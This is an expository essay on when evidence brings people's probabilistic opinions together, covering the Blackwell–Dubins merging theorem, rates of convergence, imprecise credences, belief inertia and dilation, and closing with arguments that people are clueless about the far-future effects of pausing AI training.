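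In this setting, agreement is fragile under heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto and Student's t, but it survives small doubts under the normal and exponential distributions. The lasting gap also depends on the two people expecting different shares, and it shrinks as their expectations get closer. Heavy tails can arise in ordinary cases. For example, a t distribution results when someone's doubt is normal but they are unsure of its standard deviation. Agreement is therefore fragile for inquirers who are unsure how far to trust their own estimate of the evidence's reliability.

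Agreement may not last, either. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when doubts are small enough, people's opinions come close together and stay close for any chosen length of time before they separate. In one of their examples, two people start one third apart and know the relevant probabilities to about three decimal places. The expected gap shrinks at first, starts to grow rapidly after about 30 observations, and eventually approaches 5/9, wider than at the start.

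### Testing the interpretation

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that the reliability of evidence is itself a factual question that people can investigate. Sometimes they need to know very little about it. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz 2006), an earlier version of the same work, proves that agreement returns if both people are certain that more than half of the signals will match the state. They can disagree about whether the share is 51 percent or 99 percent, because a majority of *a* signals indicates state A either way.

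Two people who start with different opinions will not come to agree if they think the signals might be systematically misleading. Suppose both think there is a 0.9 probability that the signals match the state 70 percent of the time, and a 0.1 probability that they match it only 30 percent of the time. An endless series in which 70 percent of the signals are a could mean that the state is A and the signals are reliable, or that the state is B and they are misleading. The whole series favors A by a likelihood ratio of 9. People who initially gave A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 end at 0.99 and 0.50, and further signals about the same case will not change that.

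A few cases with known answers can reduce the disagreement that remains after the endless series. Suppose the two people check the signals in ten other cases where they already know the state, and find that seven of the ten signals match it. That result is about 30 times as probable if the signals are reliable as if they are misleading, so the odds that they are reliable rise from 9 to 1 to about 267 to 1. The endless series now also has a likelihood ratio of 267. The two people end at 0.9996 and 0.97, and the gap falls from 0.49 to 0.03.

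Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, reach a similar conclusion about news passed from person to person. Suppose someone hears from endless independent sources about whether avocados are good for cholesterol. Each report goes through ten steps, with a 10 percent chance at each step that "good" turns into "bad" or the reverse. If avocados are good for cholesterol, 55.4 percent of the reports will be favorable when they arrive. A listener who knows the error rates can work out the truth from enough reports. But the share would also be 55.4 percent if avocados were bad for cholesterol and the errors were slightly lopsided, with "bad" turning into "good" 12.4 percent of the time and "good" into "bad" 7.6 percent of the time.

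A listener who is unsure of the error rates therefore cannot be certain of the answer, however many sources of the same kind there are. The listener can learn less from more distant sources and, in the limit, nothing. Jackson and colleagues conclude that someone must remove the errors or teach people how common they are.

More research can settle a dispute about interpretation when it supplies a different kind of evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues make the same point about people who choose their own experiments, which restore agreement only if they make it possible to tell the states apart. Doctors can get such evidence about a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with biopsies. They still have to assume that the test works on their next patient as it did on the patients who had biopsies, the same assumption Holland's scientists make about the light switch.

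Causal models are harder to check. Randomized trials can test a model's predictions about average effects, at least for populations like those in the trials. But nobody will learn how Maya would have done with the standard program, so Paula and Quinn can't check their opinions about her against a known answer. For a decision that a country makes only once, they could test their models on other decisions, but they would have to agree on which ones were similar enough to count.

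## Whether agreement comes in time

A country that makes a decision only once usually has to make it by some date, so it matters when evidence leads people to agree, not just whether it does. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit. It gives no rate of convergence, and two people who satisfy its conditions can disagree widely throughout any finite period, however long.

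### How quickly the coin observers merge

The skeptic and the optimist are a fairly favorable case, since they share a model and every toss gives evidence about their question. In QuantEcon's simulated run of the 65 percent coin, the distance between their opinions fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. QuantEcon also simulated 80 coins whose biases were drawn from the skeptic's own prior, so that the theorem applied. The distance averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000, when about a third of the pairs of opinions were still at least 0.30 apart.

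After many tosses, each observer's opinion about the coin's bias looks like a narrow bell curve. The gap between the centers of the two curves is 7/(n + 9), which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the width of each curve shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. How much the curves overlap depends on the ratio of the gap to the width, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the distance between the two opinions takes four times as many tosses. For the 65 percent coin, that distance is roughly 5.85/√n, so it takes about 342,000 tosses to fall to 0.01, while the observers' forecasts of the next toss are within 0.01 of each other after 691 tosses.

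| Tosses | Gap in forecasts of the next toss | Expected distance, 65 percent coin | Expected distance, bias from the skeptic's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The last column is higher because the skeptic expects coins that rarely land heads, and the observers are slowest to agree about those coins. In QuantEcon's simulation, the five slowest coins all had less than a 0.4 percent chance of heads. The optimist's prior gives almost no probability to biases that low. The optimist in effect counts seven more heads than the skeptic, and a coin with a 0.16 percent chance of heads produces only about three actual heads in 2,000 tosses. If it produces exactly three, the two observers are still about 0.82 apart.

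The rate also depends on how we measure distance. One measure is how far, on average, one person's probability would have to move along the scale of biases to match the other's. The skeptic and the optimist are then only 7/(n + 9) apart. Catalano and Lavenant (2023), in *Merging Rate of Opinions via Optimal Transport on Random Measures*, apply a more general distance of this kind to Dirichlet process priors, which statisticians choose when they don't want to assume that their data follow any particular family of curves. Two such priors are often mutually singular, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover them, but Catalano and Lavenant prove that the distance still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whatever the data. This faster agreement is also weaker, because two opinions can be very close by this measure while one person gives probability one, and the other zero, to the long-run share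 of heads being exactly 65 percent.

### Moving apart first

Catalano and Lavenant also find that two people with the same initial guess can move apart before they come together, if one is more confident in the guess. Suppose two people give heads a probability of 0.5, but one is as confident as if she had already seen 98 tosses split evenly. After ten heads in a row, she gives heads a probability of 0.55, and the other gives it 0.92.

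The expected distance between two people's opinions can also rise, so the problem is not limited to unlucky runs like that one. QuantEcon gives an example with five possibilities. Suppose one of five suspects committed a crime. Paula gives each of them a probability of 0.2. Quinn gives the first suspect 0, the next three 0.2 each and the fifth 0.4, so the distance between Paula and Quinn is 0.2. A first clue will reveal whether the culprit is one of the first two suspects.

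- If so, Quinn becomes certain that it was the second suspect, while Paula gives each of the two a probability of one half. The distance rises to 0.5.
- If not, Paula gives each of the other three one third, while Quinn gives them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The distance falls to about 0.17.

Weighting these distances by their own probabilities, Quinn expects a distance of 0.23 after the first clue and Paula expects 0.30, so both expect to disagree more than they do now. A second clue then identifies the culprit, and the distance drops to zero. If they had to make an arrest between the two clues, they would have to make it when they expect their disagreement to be greatest.

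This does not happen to the skeptic and the optimist. QuantEcon checked every possible count of heads at every stage up to 400 tosses, and in each case both observers expected the next toss to bring them closer together.

*Posterior Probabilities* (2022) shows that a single observation can also be expected to raise someone's probability for a false hypothesis, if that hypothesis is close to the truth and others are further away. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 60 percent, and someone gives equal probabilities to its being 10, 50 or 60 percent. On average, one toss raises their probability that the chance is 50 percent from 0.333 to 0.361, because the toss counts mostly against 10 percent.

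### A limit on total disagreement

There is a useful bound that holds at every finite time. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain it with a short argument due to the economist Olivier Gossner. Suppose Quinn thinks Paula's view of the whole process might be right, and his own opinion is a weighted average in which her view has a weight of at least ε. Let p be Paula's forecast of the next observation and q be Quinn's. The relative entropy, or divergence, between these forecasts is

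D(p‖q) = the sum over outcomes x of p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

The one-step divergence is zero when the forecasts match and positive otherwise. Because Paula's view makes up a share ε of Quinn's, he gives every finite history at least ε times the probability that she gives it. The ratio inside the logarithm, her probability to his, therefore never exceeds 1/ε, and the divergence between their opinions about any finite history is at most ln(1/ε). That divergence equals the sum of the one-step divergences that Paula expects. She therefore expects the one-step divergences to add up to no more than ln(1/ε), however long they watch.

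If ε = 1/1000, the limit is about 6.91. By Pinsker's inequality, two forecasts with a total variation distance of g have a divergence of at least 2g². Each period with a gap of 0.1 or more therefore uses up at least 0.02 of the limit, so Paula expects at most about 345 such periods (6.91/0.02). If her view matches the real chances, the same bound holds for the actual expected number. The starting weight matters little, since a weight of one in a million only doubles the bound.

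In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, Vovk (2018) proves a version that applies to the actual sequence of observations, not only to somebody's expectation. Two sceptics each bet against a different forecaster, much as the single Sceptic did with the urn. They have a joint strategy under which the product of their capitals measures how much the forecasts have differed. If neither sceptic has multiplied the starting money by more than 20, the forecasts have differed by 0.1 or more in at most 596 periods.

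These bounds don't determine when the periods of disagreement occur. They could come first or after a thousand years of matching forecasts. We can learn a little more by fixing a deadline. Gossner and Tomala (2008), in *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning*, use relative entropy to bound the average distance between forecasts over a given number of periods. With a weight of 1/1000, Pinsker's inequality limits the expected average gap to about 0.19 over the first 100 periods and 0.02 over the first 10,000, though the gap could still be large in a period when agreement matters.

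*The speed of rational learning* (Sandroni and Smorodinsky 1999) proves that when the true chances are absolutely continuous with respect to someone's beliefs, that person's forecasts approach the chances at a rate of 1/√t "with density one". Exceptions to this rate make up a vanishing share of all periods, but they can occur in any particular period, so this result also does not guarantee that the forecasts will be that close to the chances by a given deadline.

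Broad priors make timing harder to predict. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, consider a forecaster who gives some weight to every process a computer could simulate, and more weight to simpler ones. They point out that a prior this broad rules out useful statements about accuracy at any particular time. Suppose every observation is the same detailed picture, which takes about six million bits to describe. The bound on total errors then allows about six million errors, but a sensible forecaster would expect a repeat after seeing the picture a few times.

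Chernov and colleagues therefore prove a bound on later errors that depends mainly on how much the past leaves unknown about the process. In this example, the first picture reveals almost everything, so few errors remain. If the past contains little information about what will govern the future, the bound stays large. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) adds that no similar bound was known for priors in general.

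### When the decisive observation comes last

Now suppose the dispute is about one distant event. Engineers have buried a container of nuclear waste, and inspectors will check it every year. Paula thinks the probability that it will leak in its thousandth year is 0.9, while Quinn thinks it is 0.1. Both are sure that it will not leak before then, and that the earlier inspections will look the same whether or not it leaks that year.

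For 999 years, Paula's and Quinn's forecasts of the next inspection match, while their opinions about the whole future stay 0.8 apart. In the thousandth year they see whether the container leaks, and the distance drops to zero, too late to help anyone who had to decide whether to replace the container. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds, because the evidence is complete, unlike the bounded evidence of the previous section, and each person's opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. The relative-entropy bound also holds. Quinn's opinion includes Paula's with a weight of 1/9, which limits the total divergence to 2.20, and the final inspection alone contributes 1.76.

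Earlier evidence could help if it were relevant to the leak. Engineers might corrode samples of the same metal in a laboratory, or study older containers. They would then be treating the leak as one of many similar events, as the coin observers treated the tosses when they assumed that the same bias governs toss 1 and toss 10,000. The coin observers agree quickly because of this assumption. Two people who don't share a similar assumption about the container, perhaps because one doubts that a few years in acid resemble a thousand years in clay, have no reason to expect agreement before the leak.

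### Evidence that stops or disappears

The theorems assume an endless stream of observations, but institutions close and observers die. Suppose each toss of the 65 percent coin has one chance in a thousand of being the last. The skeptic and the optimist need about 3,400 tosses to bring their forecasts of the whole future within 0.1 of each other, and the chance that the tosses continue that long is about 3 percent. They need only 61 tosses to bring their forecasts of the next toss within 0.1, and the chance of getting that many is 94 percent.

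The disputed event may itself leave no one to gather more evidence. If two people disagree about whether some disaster will kill everyone, and it does, the one who expected it cannot use it to persuade the other.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce accepted that human perversity could postpone the settlement of opinion indefinitely, and could even make everyone accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasted. But he held that if another species of inquirers arose after our extinction, they would eventually reach the true opinion. He also raised the problem of unrecorded facts, lost ancient books and other "buried secrets". He replied that it is unphilosophical to suppose that investigation would fail to answer any question with a clear meaning "if it were carried far enough". He noted that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what distant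 stars are made of, and that nobody could guess what ten thousand years of science would achieve.

Peirce was explaining what he meant by truth and reality, and a claim about what would happen if investigation never ended may be enough for that. People with a deadline cannot use it to work out what to expect. The claim is also doubtful when applied to lost records, because the traces of an event can fade while people are still looking for them.

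Sober and Steel describe how fast a system's present state can stop being evidence about its past. In one of their examples, a system has two states, 0 and 1. A system in state 0 has a 0.96 probability of being in state 0 at the next observation, and a system in state 1 has a 0.98 probability of being in state 1. Finding the system in state 0 is therefore 48 times as probable if it was in state 0 before as if it was in state 1. If the same step repeats, this likelihood ratio falls to 4.5 after ten steps, 1.14 after 50 and 1.006 after 100. An observer who arrives at the hundredth step learns almost nothing about the starting state from the present one, however carefully they examine it.

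For systems of this general kind, the information that the present carries about the past decays exponentially. Sober and Steel apply the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run, we are all dead" to the classic theorem that this information approaches zero as time goes to infinity. Life on Earth is only 3.8 billion years old, so the relevant question is how much information survives for that long, which depends on the process. Fossils help less than we might expect, because a fossil may belong to a relative instead of an ancestor, seldom preserves behavior or molecules, and also decays.

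Where records fade, evidence is lost as time passes, and an inquiry into the past may have its best evidence on the first day. The merging theorems leave out this loss because they assume that everyone keeps every observation forever, so more time can only add evidence.

### Whether partial agreement is enough

People can often act together long before their opinions merge. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm's customers choose between a customized product and a standard one. A customer prefers the customized product if she thinks the firm is more than 50 percent likely to make a high effort. Suppose the firm always makes a high effort, but customers start out thinking there is a one in a thousand chance that it is the kind of firm that always does. Each time customers think high effort is no more than 50 percent likely and then see it, the probability they give to that kind of firm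 at least doubles. Ten doublings would take it above 1, so this can happen at most nine times. After that, every customer makes the same choice as someone who knew the firm always makes a high effort.

Nine periods is far fewer than 345, but that figure assumes customers see the firm's effort directly. If they see only a sign that is favorable two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort, the relative-entropy bound allows about 122 periods, in expectation, in which a customer might choose wrongly. Mailath and Samuelson acknowledge that learning may take a long time. The delay does not matter in their model because they consider a firm patient enough to wait, but someone with a deadline cannot wait.

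When evidence is plentiful, high stakes delay action less than one might expect. In the urn example, the doubter needs about 60 typical draws to think the 60 percent hypothesis more likely than not. If the loss from acting on the hypothesis when it is false would be a thousand times the gain from acting on it when it is true, the doubter needs about 145 draws to justify acting. The increase is small because the odds in favor of a true hypothesis tend to grow exponentially with the number of draws. If each observation were much weaker evidence, both numbers would be much larger.

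Disagreement also matters less when opinions are close, even if people still choose differently. A result in Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* implies that if Quinn chooses for both of them, Paula will think his choice worse than her own by at most twice the distance between their forecasts, as a share of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If their forecasts are 0.01 apart, the loss is at most 2 percent of that difference.

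Over a long series of decisions, the extra loss from not knowing the chances becomes small relative to the total loss. Suppose each decision can lose at most one unit, and someone who knew the chances would expect to lose 10,000 units in total. A person who started by giving those chances a weight of 1/1000 would expect to lose at most about 533 more. This is a strong defense of partial agreement for insurers, doctors and others who make many similar decisions, but a weaker one for a single decision with enormous stakes, where 2 percent of the difference between the best and worst outcomes may be more than anyone is willing to lose.

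Partial agreement also helps with a decision only if it covers what the decision depends on. Paula and Quinn agree about next year's inspection of the container, but that does not help them decide whether to replace it. Paula puts the chance of a leak at 90 percent and Quinn puts it at 10 percent. If replacement is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 5 percent, they can agree to replace the container today. If the threshold is 50 percent, they will disagree for 999 years about whether to replace it, and none of the inspections in that time will bring them any closer.

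## Whether evidence narrows an indeterminate opinion

Someone who finds Paula's and Quinn's reasons about the container equally good may not want to adopt 90 percent, 10 percent or any single figure in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives a similar example about global warming. If 0.75 seems a reasonable probability that temperatures will rise by more than four degrees by 2080, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would be wrong.

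An imprecise credence represents an indeterminate opinion by a set of probability functions instead of one. For example, a person's credence that a container will leak might be the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. When evidence arrives, the person conditionalizes every function in the set. According to *Should you go with your best guess?*, such opinions could leave us clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future. Merging here concerns one person's opinion, which narrows only if the functions in the set move closer together.

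Nielsen and Stewart mention the philosopher Isaac Levi's distinction between two ways of reading such a set. On the first, the person has a precise credence that nobody can measure exactly. On the second, the person has no precise credence, and the set describes their opinion completely. The second reading is the controversial one, because it implies that if the range never narrows, the person never has a definite opinion, however much they learn.

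### When all the members come together

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem compares two opinions at a time. In *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, Schervish and Seidenfeld extend it to sets of opinions. Their strongest result, as Stewart and Nielsen state it, concerns a finite list of opinions and all their weighted averages. If every opinion in the set gives probability zero to the same events, the largest distance between any two members almost surely goes to zero.

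Suppose someone cannot choose between the skeptic's opinion about the coin, the optimist's and the mixtures of the two. Two mixtures can never be further apart than the skeptic and the optimist are. Conditionalizing a mixture gives another mixture, made from the skeptic's and the optimist's new opinions with new weights. If the first toss lands heads, for example, an even mixture shifts to a weight of 1/9 on the skeptic's new opinion and 8/9 on the optimist's, because the optimist had given heads eight times the skeptic's probability. At every stage, therefore, no two opinions in the set are further apart than the skeptic's and the optimist's. In QuantEcon's run of 600 tosses, that maximum distance fell to 0.23.

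Levi suggested that people who disagree can start from the set of all weighted averages of their opinions, which commits them only to what they already agree on, and hope that evidence will narrow the set. Stewart and Nielsen think the theorem supports this hope if the group is finite and its members assign probability zero to the same events. The theorem also requires complete evidence, since limited evidence can leave the range of opinions wide.

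When no finite list generates the set, the result depends on the topology, which defines when opinions count as close. Roughly, a set is compact if it contains its limits and finitely many of its members come close to all the rest. Under total variation distance, opinions are close if they give similar probabilities to all events at once. Schervish and Seidenfeld show that opinions in a set compact in this sense may merge only in a weaker way.

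A set of opinions might contain the opinion that a coin is fair and, for every finite run of tosses, an opinion that differs only in giving heads a probability of 0.75 immediately after that run. An opinion that differs after one particular run of ten tosses starts only 0.0002 away from the fair-coin opinion, because that run is so improbable. The set is compact, and any two of its members merge. But whatever run occurs, one member differs from the others by 0.25 about the next toss, so the whole set never merges. We can say only that any member we name in advance will very probably be close to the fair-coin opinion at a late stage.

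A looser topology counts opinions as close if they give similar probabilities to each event on some finite list. Suppose one member of a set spreads its probability evenly over all the biases from 0 to 1. Each of the others divides the scale into equal stripes and makes every second stripe three times as probable as its neighbors. As the stripes get finer, they affect the probability of any particular event less and less, so the set is compact in the looser sense. But after any number of tosses, some members have stripes too fine for that many tosses to tell apart, and these remain about 0.25 from the even member in total variation. Here even the weaker kind of merging fails. In a companion paper, *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions*, Seidenfeld and Schervish (1990) describe the same dependence in terms of the size of a community of investigators.

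Stewart and Nielsen extend the result for finite lists to uncertain evidence. They assume that everyone learns by Jeffrey conditioning, that everyone assigns the same new probabilities to what they observed, and that Huttegger's conditions for two people hold. The proof needs extra work because the average of two updated members may not be the update of any original member. They prove that the set still merges, and that for each event all its members approach the same probability. An initial range of 0.1 to 0.9 might narrow to 0.8, for example, whereas complete evidence learned with certainty would take it to 0 or 1.

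Someone who reports the probability of a different member of the set after each observation will also converge. Schervish and Seidenfeld concluded that long-run agreement does not require people to conditionalize their own priors. Stewart and Nielsen accept this but doubt that the result depends much on sets, because anyone who stays within 1/n of a conditionalizer after n observations will converge too.

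### Two sets of priors for one coin

The skeptic and the optimist both have Beta priors, a family that is easy to describe with imaginary tosses. A person with a Beta prior learns as if they had already seen λ tosses, of which a share γ landed heads. The number λ is the prior's total weight. The skeptic and the optimist both have a weight of 9, with shares of 1/9 and 8/9. After n real tosses with h heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is

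(γλ + h) / (λ + n).

In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) uses this formula to show that some sets of Beta priors learn and others do not. The first example is the set of all Beta priors with a total weight of 2. Before any tosses, γ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and so can the probability of heads. After n tosses, the probability lies between h/(n + 2) and (h + 2)/(n + 2), a range of width 2/(n + 2). The table shows what happens if 65 percent of the tosses land heads.

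| Tosses | Weight 2 | Weight 1,000 | Every Beta prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.06 to 0.97 | 0 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.6499 to 0.6501 | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0 to 1 |

The members of the weight-2 set also merge about the whole future, although no finite list generates the set. After n tosses of this coin, the largest distance between any two members is about 1.67/√n, or about 0.02 after 10,000 tosses.

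If the set contains every Beta prior, of any weight, the range of probabilities for heads never narrows, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose 65 of the first 100 tosses land heads. A prior with a share of 0.999 and a weight of 3,800 still gives heads a probability of 0.99, and one with a share of 0.001 and a weight of 7,100 gives it 0.01. After a million tosses, 65% of them heads, priors with the same shares and 10,000 times those weights give the same two probabilities.

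Updating any one of these priors on the tosses eventually brings its estimate close to the coin's bias. They all give probability zero to the same events, so any two of them merge. But no number of tosses brings all the estimates close at once, because there is always a heavier prior whose estimate has hardly moved.

### Stubborn priors and extreme ones

An obvious remedy is to remove the priors with extreme starting points. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, raised this possibility in 2010 without endorsing it. Bradley lists Susanna Rinard and Daniel Lassiter among those who have proposed something similar.

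*Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, by Vallinder, proves that the remedy fails. Suppose we keep only the priors that initially give heads a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. A prior that starts at 0.899 with a weight of 43,000 still gives heads a probability of 0.89. After any finite run of tosses, every number between 0.1 and 0.9 is still the probability that some prior in the set gives to heads, so the range never narrows.

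Vallinder suggests we might instead limit the ratio of a prior's imaginary heads to imaginary tails. But keeping that ratio between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1 is the same as keeping the starting point between 0.1 and 0.9, so this suggestion also fails by his own theorem.

Bradley blames the failure to learn on stubborn priors, those with great weight. Setting a maximum weight restores learning, even if the set keeps its extreme starting points, as the weight-2 set does. The statistician Peter Walley had already developed this idea in the 1990s in a form that also covers observations with more than two possible outcomes.

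It is less clear what would justify any particular maximum. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart argued in 2019 that people who reject arbitrary credences must include every prior consistent with their evidence and the principles of rationality. Bradley replies that one such principle might require a minimum response to evidence. For example, if ten heads in a row must raise the bottom of the range to at least 0.5, the maximum weight is 10. He thinks the exact requirement depends on how much risk of error a person will accept. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (2020), Moss also holds that a rational person's opinions must respond to evidence, but she applies this requirement to the set as a whole. Bradley answers that a limit on each prior's weight is enough for the coin.

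The choice of maximum matters a great deal after few tosses but hardly at all after many, because the range eventually closes in on the same value under any maximum. The range narrows to a width of 0.1 after 18 tosses if the maximum is 2, but only after 9,000 if it is 1,000. After 100 tosses, someone will therefore have a fairly definite opinion or almost none, depending on the maximum, which the tosses don't determine.

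### Whether inertia is a correct report of ignorance

Joyce accepts belief inertia in the coin case. He argues that a person who knows nothing about the coin's bias also knows nothing about how tosses should change her opinion. Bradley agrees when ignorance is complete. The set of all probability functions includes some on which a head makes another head less likely, and someone who cannot exclude those has no basis for learning from the tosses. But Bradley adds that people are almost never so ignorant. Anyone who knows that the tosses are all of one coin can exclude such functions, and if she also limits the weights, she will learn.

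Vallinder thinks that Joyce's reasons for accepting inertia about the coin lead to inertia about almost everything. Joyce wants a person's set to contain exactly the credence functions compatible with her evidence. Before she has any evidence, she can rule out almost no functions. If she learns an event's chance, she should match her credence to it, but this does not tell her how probable each chance is. So for every proposition that could be either true or false, her credences initially range from 0 to 1.

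Vallinder then considers how the agent could narrow that range. The coin example shows that frequencies will not help her. The physical symmetry of a coin would help only if she already trusted a theory about which features of a toss matter, and her credence in that theory also ranges from 0 to 1. Nor can she rely on experts, because her credence that somebody is an expert has the same range. She could still say that four heads in a row are more probable than five, because every function in her set agrees. But her credence in any proposition would still range from 0 to 1 unless her evidence logically settled that proposition.

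The argument is persuasive against the demand that evidence alone must select the set. Vallinder does not offer it as an objection to imprecise credences in general, and he considers several ways to escape:

- People could leave out some compatible functions by their own judgment. This makes the starting set partly subjective.
- They could discard any function that had given too low a probability to what they then observed. With a threshold of 0.01, a function on which the coin is fair survives seven tosses learned one at a time, but not the same seven learned together, because it gives that particular run a probability of 1/128. Vallinder notes that the order of the evidence can matter too, and that the set may end up empty.
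- They could attach a weight to each function and let the weights change with the evidence. The range would stay the same, but the person could become more confident in one part of it than in another.

The first two clearly go beyond the evidence, as Joyce complained that precise credences do. This leaves defenders of imprecise credences with the more modest advantage that a person who must go beyond the evidence can stay closer to it with a range than with a single number.

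### When either result widens the range

Evidence can also widen a range. Let G be the event that the coin's first owner was left-handed, and suppose someone's credence in G runs from 0.1 to 0.9. She is certain that the coin is fair and that the owner's handedness makes no difference to how it lands. As before, there is a match if G is true and the next toss lands heads, or if G is false and it lands tails.

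If a function in her set gives G a probability of g, it gives a match a probability of g/2 + (1 − g)/2, which is always 1/2. Her credence in a match is therefore exactly 1/2 before she learns how the coin landed. Once she learns the result, the probability of a match becomes g if the coin landed heads and 1 − g if it landed tails. Either way, her credence in a match now runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, use the term dilation for cases like this, where the range for some event widens whichever result the person learns.

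The philosophers Roger White and Brett Topey see dilation as a reason to reject imprecise credences. Dilation seems more reasonable than the alternative, though it does seem strange that she knows in advance that seeing the coin will turn a definite opinion into a vague one. After the coin lands heads, a match and G amount to the same thing, so she must have the same credence in both. If her credence in a match stayed at 1/2, her credence in G would also have to become 1/2, and a toss she considers irrelevant would have made her vague opinion about the owner definite. The same toss moved Paula and Quinn from agreement on a match to credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and neither of them had made a mistake.

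Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* shows that dilation is not the opposite of merging, though some statisticians have presented it that way. The functions that give G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 stay 0.8 apart in total variation after the toss, as Paula's and Quinn's opinions did. If she later learns whether the owner was left-handed, every function in her set will give the match the same probability.

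Stewart and Nielsen call it distention when the largest total variation distance between probability functions in a set grows whichever result the person learns. In their example, one function assigns four outcomes the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and another assigns them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the distance is 0.1. Learning that the truth is among the first two outcomes raises the distance to 0.17, and learning that it is among the last two raises it to 0.11, although no event dilates.

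Dilation does have a practical drawback. Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good showed that a person with precise credences who maximizes expected value never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free information before deciding. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if there is a match. Before the toss, every probability function in her set gives the ticket an expected profit of $10. Once she sees how the coin landed, some give it an expected loss of $30, whether the coin shows heads or tails. If she judges each choice by the least favorable function, she will buy the ticket before the toss but refuse it after seeing the coin, and she would pay up to $10 to avoid seeing the coin before deciding.

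This cost comes partly from the cautious rule. Someone with a precise credence of 0.1 in G would prefer to see the coin first and would buy only if it landed tails, for an expected profit of $25. Any other precise credence from 0.1 to 0.9 gives an expected profit of at least $10, so nobody with such a credence would pay to avoid seeing the coin.

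## The view that research leaves the far-future sign of AI interventions open

In the examples so far, everyone could name the events they disagreed about. Paula and Quinn disagreed about the container, but both knew what a leak was. A one-year pause in AI training, however, might affect the far future in ways that neither side has thought of. Some researchers conclude that nobody has a justified view about whether the pause's total effect would be good or bad.

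### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni has developed this position in the most detail. DiGiovanni (2026) sets it out in a Forum post that shares the title *Cluelessness* with Greaves's paper. The target is impartial altruism, the aim of making things go better for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. The argument has three premises:

1. Normative: we are justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if we "expect", at least roughly, that an idealized version of ourselves would give it the higher expected value after adding up all the possible consequences. A rule of thumb that happens to favor the action is not enough.
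2. Conceptual: if we understand the consequences coarsely enough, we have no argument for expecting that idealized self to rank the first action above the second, below it or level with it. We should then neither give each action a precise expected value nor force a best guess about which is better.
3. Empirical: because of unawareness, if nothing else, our understanding of any two actions' consequences is that coarse.

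DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. On this view, pausing and not pausing are incomparable rather than equally good. If they were equally good, a small extra argument for pausing would make it the better choice. But suppose someone has a set of priors on which the advantage of pausing ranges from −4 to 5. An extra argument worth 0.1 shifts the range to −3.9 to 5.1, which still includes both negative and positive values, so it doesn't settle whether pausing is better.

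DiGiovanni's conclusion is about attempts to improve the whole future, where he thinks we lack both an understanding of the relevant mechanisms and a long record of success. People have both in everyday decisions, so he doesn't think unawareness undermines those. He also doesn't think that unforeseen effects are mostly harmful, or that nothing we do matters. Honesty and compassion can still guide people who have no idea about total consequences.

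Richard Ngo objects that people solve ordinary problems without precise models and without thinking of everything, so it is unclear why the same limitations should leave them clueless about the impartial good. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree, and that our understanding is too coarse once a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. We can check whether a comparison depends on such choices, but doing so requires some idea of how much the missing details could matter.

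According to DiGiovanni, other critics hold that some actions are so obviously better than others that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. He answers that nobody can perceive an action's total consequences directly, so the intuition is only as reliable as the beliefs about consequences behind it. Even if the critics are right about some actions, their objection does not apply to the pause, because informed people disagree about which option is better.

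Jim Buhler reaches a similar conclusion by considering unawareness, which he calls determinative when the possibilities someone has not thought of decide whether an action is good overall. In his example, Lola is considering donating to a campaign for solar geoengineering. Even if she knew everything the campaign would do to the climate, she would not know whether to donate, because the campaign might also change the chance of other catastrophes by affecting wars over resources or making some technologies permanent.

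Many longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) think the safest strategy is to prevent irreversible outcomes and leave later generations free to choose. Buhler thinks the problem extends to this strategy too. Its supporters have to show that later generations would use their freedom well, and that a particular measure would preserve it. One argument for a pause relies on this strategy, since a pause is supposed to give people more time before anyone does something irreversible.

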